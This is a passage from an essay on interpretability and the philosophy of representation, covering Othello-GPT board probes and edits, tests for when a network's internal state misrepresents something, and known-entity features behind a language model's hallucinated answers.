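| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let $m$ be 1 for one of "my" discs and −1 for one of "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If $c$ is 1 for black and −1 for white, then

$$c = m\,t$$

Recovering the colour from $m$ and $t$ requires multiplying them. A linear probe can only add multiples of them, so the task needs a nonlinear probe. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either coding into the other, so the activations carry the information for both.

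Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the board. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation vector at every layer. The next table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 positions.

| Edit | Activations left alone | Gradient method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Emptying a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

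The older gradient method used a probe for black and white and worked almost as well, so successful edits alone do not show which content is right. But that method computes a new adjustment for each position, so it can push the activations one way on Black's turns and the opposite way on White's. The newer method adds the same direction every time. A direction for "black" should make the square black on either player's turn, whereas a direction for "mine" should make it black on Black's turns and white on White's. The low error rate is what we would expect from a direction for "mine". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, confirms that editing along linear directions worked only with the "mine or yours" coding.

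Other parts of the network also fit this reading. Some attention heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's, so each head alternates between attending to odd and even moves as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem the natural labels to someone looking at a board.

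### The contents that remain

Some rival descriptions pass all of these tests. For example, "mine" could also mean "the colour of the disc that the next move will add". The two descriptions pick out the same discs in every position, so no edit to a square can distinguish between them.

The direction for "empty" also has a competing interpretation, "not played". Discs never leave the board in Othello, so a square outside the centre is empty exactly when no earlier move was played there. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads write a vector for each played move that points almost opposite to the "empty" direction (the average cosine was −0.86). They conclude that the direction encodes "not played", which is a fact about the list of moves rather than the board. A game in which discs could leave the board would distinguish the two interpretations, because a square could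 then be empty even though it had been played.

The network never saw a board, so whether it represents one at all depends on its wide role. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects the network's internal model to the game through a convention that assigns each move token to a square. If the people who recorded the games had labelled the squares from the opposite corner, the same lists of legal moves would have been possible, because Othello's starting position looks the same when the board is rotated 180 degrees. Training could then have produced the same network, but its states would have stood for different squares.

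Later work complicates the account of the network's narrow role. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. When they subtracted it for one of those discs, the average number of errors, measured against the board with that disc changed back, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. From about mid-game, the network also sometimes got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board. Edits to the board still worked in this part of the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network may combine the board with simpler shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein cite later evidence for such a combination.

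Li and colleagues, including three researchers from the original experiment, revisited its multi-layer edits in 2025. They compare the activations to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while other layers are already using it. The board may be readable from the activations at one layer, but controlling it can require edits at several.

Other studies tested how general the result is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found a linear representation of the board in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions found with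 the ordinary rules could edit the board under a variant about as well as the variant's own directions, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. This suggests that the directions represent something the games share, such as who owns a square, rather than something tied to a single set of rules.

### Moving a state towards the truth

Once a researcher has proposed a content, she can ask whether the network has got it wrong on a particular input. Harding tests this with what she calls a *correct* intervention ("correct" is a verb here). Let $p$ be the true label distribution for the input. The intervention $a$ has to move the verdict of every plausible probe $g$ closer to it:

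$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,g(a(h))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,g(h)\big)$$

The intervention must also leave the probe readings for other properties almost unchanged. The activation vector $h$ misrepresents the property if this intervention improves the network's output.

In the "waltzes" example, the true label is "noun". If a probe gives "noun" a probability of 20%, the divergence is 2.32 bits. An intervention that raises the probability to 70% lowers the divergence to 0.51 bits. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, treating "waltzes" as a verb at least partly caused its error.

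Swapping in an activation vector from another sentence would be a weaker test. As Harding points out, it shows what would have happened if the activation had been what it was for the other sentence. The experimenter has to assume that the network represented the other sentence correctly.

The edits to Othello-GPT moved its state away from the true board. When the network trained on serious players' games proposes an illegal move, a researcher could use the same kind of edit to move the state towards the true board. If the probe's output is wrong for one square, the researcher can correct that square's state and check whether the illegal move disappears. If the output is already right for every relevant square, the fault probably lies in how later layers use the board state.

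Taken literally, Harding's definition includes some cases that few people would call mistakes. Suppose the word is a noun, the probes already give "noun" a probability of 60%, and raising this to 95% makes BERT accept the sentence. The state then counts as misrepresenting the word, even though "noun" was already the most probable classification. Requiring the probes' original classification to be wrong would exclude such cases.

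The test cannot determine what the cells represent either. Silencing the frog's cells when a pellet passes would improve the outcome whatever they represent, because the frog would not swallow the pellet. Silencing them corrects an error if they represent flies, but if they represent small dark moving things, they had represented the pellet correctly and silencing them makes them less accurate.

### The algorithm that copies every mistake

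Geiger and colleagues raise a related problem with inferring what a network represents from the algorithm that best fits it. A network might do the same-or-different task by comparing the two relations, but wrongly treat the second pair as matching when it is (0, 1). It is natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair as the same.

If we swap the structure for the second relation over all 256 combinations of base and source, the intended circuit predicts 75% of the results and fails whenever the source has the troublesome pair. If we replace $B_2$ with a variable $B_2^*$ that is 1 if the objects match *or* if they are 0 and 1 in that order, the revised circuit predicts every result. But if the structure represents what $B_2^*$ stands for, the network made no mistake about the pair.

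A researcher could absorb any error in this way, which is a version of Fodor's disjunction problem. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we are sometimes justified in preferring an algorithm that fits the network less well. They mention two possible grounds. One is that the intended circuit is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a network will do next. The other is that the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the intended circuit the ideal it moves towards.

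Simplicity works well for isolated errors, because $B_2^*$ needs a special clause for one pair, but less well for systematic ones. Suppose a network judges whether two objects are the same by comparing only their colours. "Same colour" is a simple description that fits the network's state perfectly, so by this criterion the state is never wrong, and the fault lies in relying on colour. The frog is a similar case, because its cells respond to all small dark moving things.

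The appeal to correction applies only to systems that correct themselves. A language model that checks its own answers might qualify, but Othello-GPT has no such process after training.

### What training selected for

A third reply appeals to the network's training history. On Shea's theory, a state represents the condition that helps explain why the behaviour stabilised by training succeeded. If training rewarded the faulty network for correct answers, its structure for the second pair was useful because it usually showed whether the objects matched. The exception for 0 and 1 never contributed to that success, so the structure represents sameness and is wrong about 0 and 1.

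History leaves some ambiguities. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's state is about food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them something to eat. Karen Neander, who also bases content on biological function, holds that it is about something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system can detect. Fodor objected that if flies and dark specks always went together in the frog's past, selection favoured responding to each equally. Training on Othello likewise gives no reason to prefer "mine" to "the colour of the next disc".

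The learning history of modern language models is harder to interpret. Harding notes that these models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and that they also pick up tasks from examples in the prompt, which may or may not count as the right kind of learning. The first stage rewards predicting what people wrote, so a state that leads a model to repeat a popular myth may be doing what that stage selected it for, even if a later stage rewarded accuracy.

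Historical theories also imply that no intervention on a finished network could fully settle what it represents. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Theories that base content on evolutionary history imply that Swampman's states have no content, although they have the same causal organisation as the person's. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but thinks he would acquire them as he learned from his successes and failures. If Shea is right, a network that got Othello-GPT's weights by chance would also have no settled contents at first, although every intervention would affect it and Othello-GPT identically.

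### Whether a representation must be able to err

Yetman avoids part of this dispute by leaving misrepresentation out of his conditions. He rejects the idea that accurate representation explains success and inaccurate representation explains failure. If a map of Toronto has the highways right and everything else wrong, a driver who uses only the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. What a representation explains depends on how the system uses it, so Yetman sees no need for a test of error when deciding whether something is a representation. He adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

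The highway example is a persuasive objection to a simple link between accuracy and success. But it relies on the map being wrong about the smaller streets, so it gives no reason to think that something could represent the city without any possibility of error. The argument from knowledge has a similar limit, because a state that counts as knowledge could have been a false belief if the world had been different, and Harding requires only that error be possible in principle.

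The two views may therefore differ more about how to find representations than about what they are. Yetman can identify a representation without first showing how it could be wrong, but anyone who wants to explain a model's errors, as Harding does, still needs a standard for calling a state wrong.

### Familiar names and false answers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a mechanism in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that tests these views. When someone asks about a person, some features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, promote an answer like "I don't know" by default. Other features are active for well-known names and suppress these default features. The model therefore names basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but does not name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated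 the known-entity features for Batkin, the model gave a made-up answer.

The mechanism sometimes fails. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default response, although the model could not retrieve one of his papers.

Whether the features misrepresented anything depends on their content. If they represent "this name is familiar", they were accurate, and the error came from treating familiarity as a sign that an answer was available. If they represent "I can answer this question", they were inaccurate. Under either reading, reducing their activation should make the model more likely to decline to answer, which would be an improvement, so Harding's test does not distinguish between the two readings.

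The simpler reading of the features is "this name is familiar", because it needs no exception for Karpathy. If later training rewarded the model for answering when it had the answer and for declining when it did not, that training supports the reading "I can answer this". Yetman could count the features as a representation without settling whether they were in error.

Unlike the frog's history, the model's inputs and tasks are easy to vary. A researcher could ask obscure questions about famous people and easy questions about obscure people, to see which property the features follow. If they follow familiarity, she is still only at the same stage as with the frog and the pellet. It would be more useful to ask the model both "Have you heard of this person?" and "Can you name one of their papers?", and to change the features in each case. If the change affected both answers equally strongly,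 that would support the familiarity reading, whereas an effect on only the second answer would support the other reading.

### What belief would add

Even a settled content would not make a state a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions for belief in language models, which Yetman compares with his own. The state must carry information about whether statements are *true*, and the model must use it in the way appropriate to belief when producing text. There are three further conditions:

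- **Accuracy:** the state is generally right about statements whose truth the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together, so that it does not mark both a statement and its denial as true.
- **Uniformity:** it marks truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.

Othello-GPT's state for a square does not qualify, because it is about who owns a disc, not whether a statement is true. The known-entity features do not qualify either, at least if they track familiarity.

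Goldstein and Levinstein argue that belief also involves dispositions to act, since nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and such dispositions. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive of stable dispositions to act, but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

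### Known effects without a known meaning

Both sides in these disputes assume that the rival contents can be put into words. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that this may not always be possible. A researcher might locate a structure, predict when it will be active and reliably change the output by intervening on it, yet have no human concept for the distinction it draws. Pierucci and colleagues separate *identifying* a structure in this way from *interpreting* it.

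Part of their argument is that a network with $N$ possible internal states has $2^N$ ways to divide those states into two groups, far more than anyone could describe briefly. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary, so this does not show that any trained network uses an indescribable distinction. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether one does. They also point out that most methods start from a human label, such as refusal or sentiment, so the familiar concepts researchers keep finding may partly reflect what they looked for.

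They propose looking for structures that recur across many contexts and have specific, repeatable effects, but to which different interpretation methods give weak or conflicting labels. Conflicting labels alone would not be enough, because the right concept may be an ordinary one that nobody has tried. Linear probes for the colours of Othello discs, for example, had failed before Nanda and colleagues tried "mine" and "yours".
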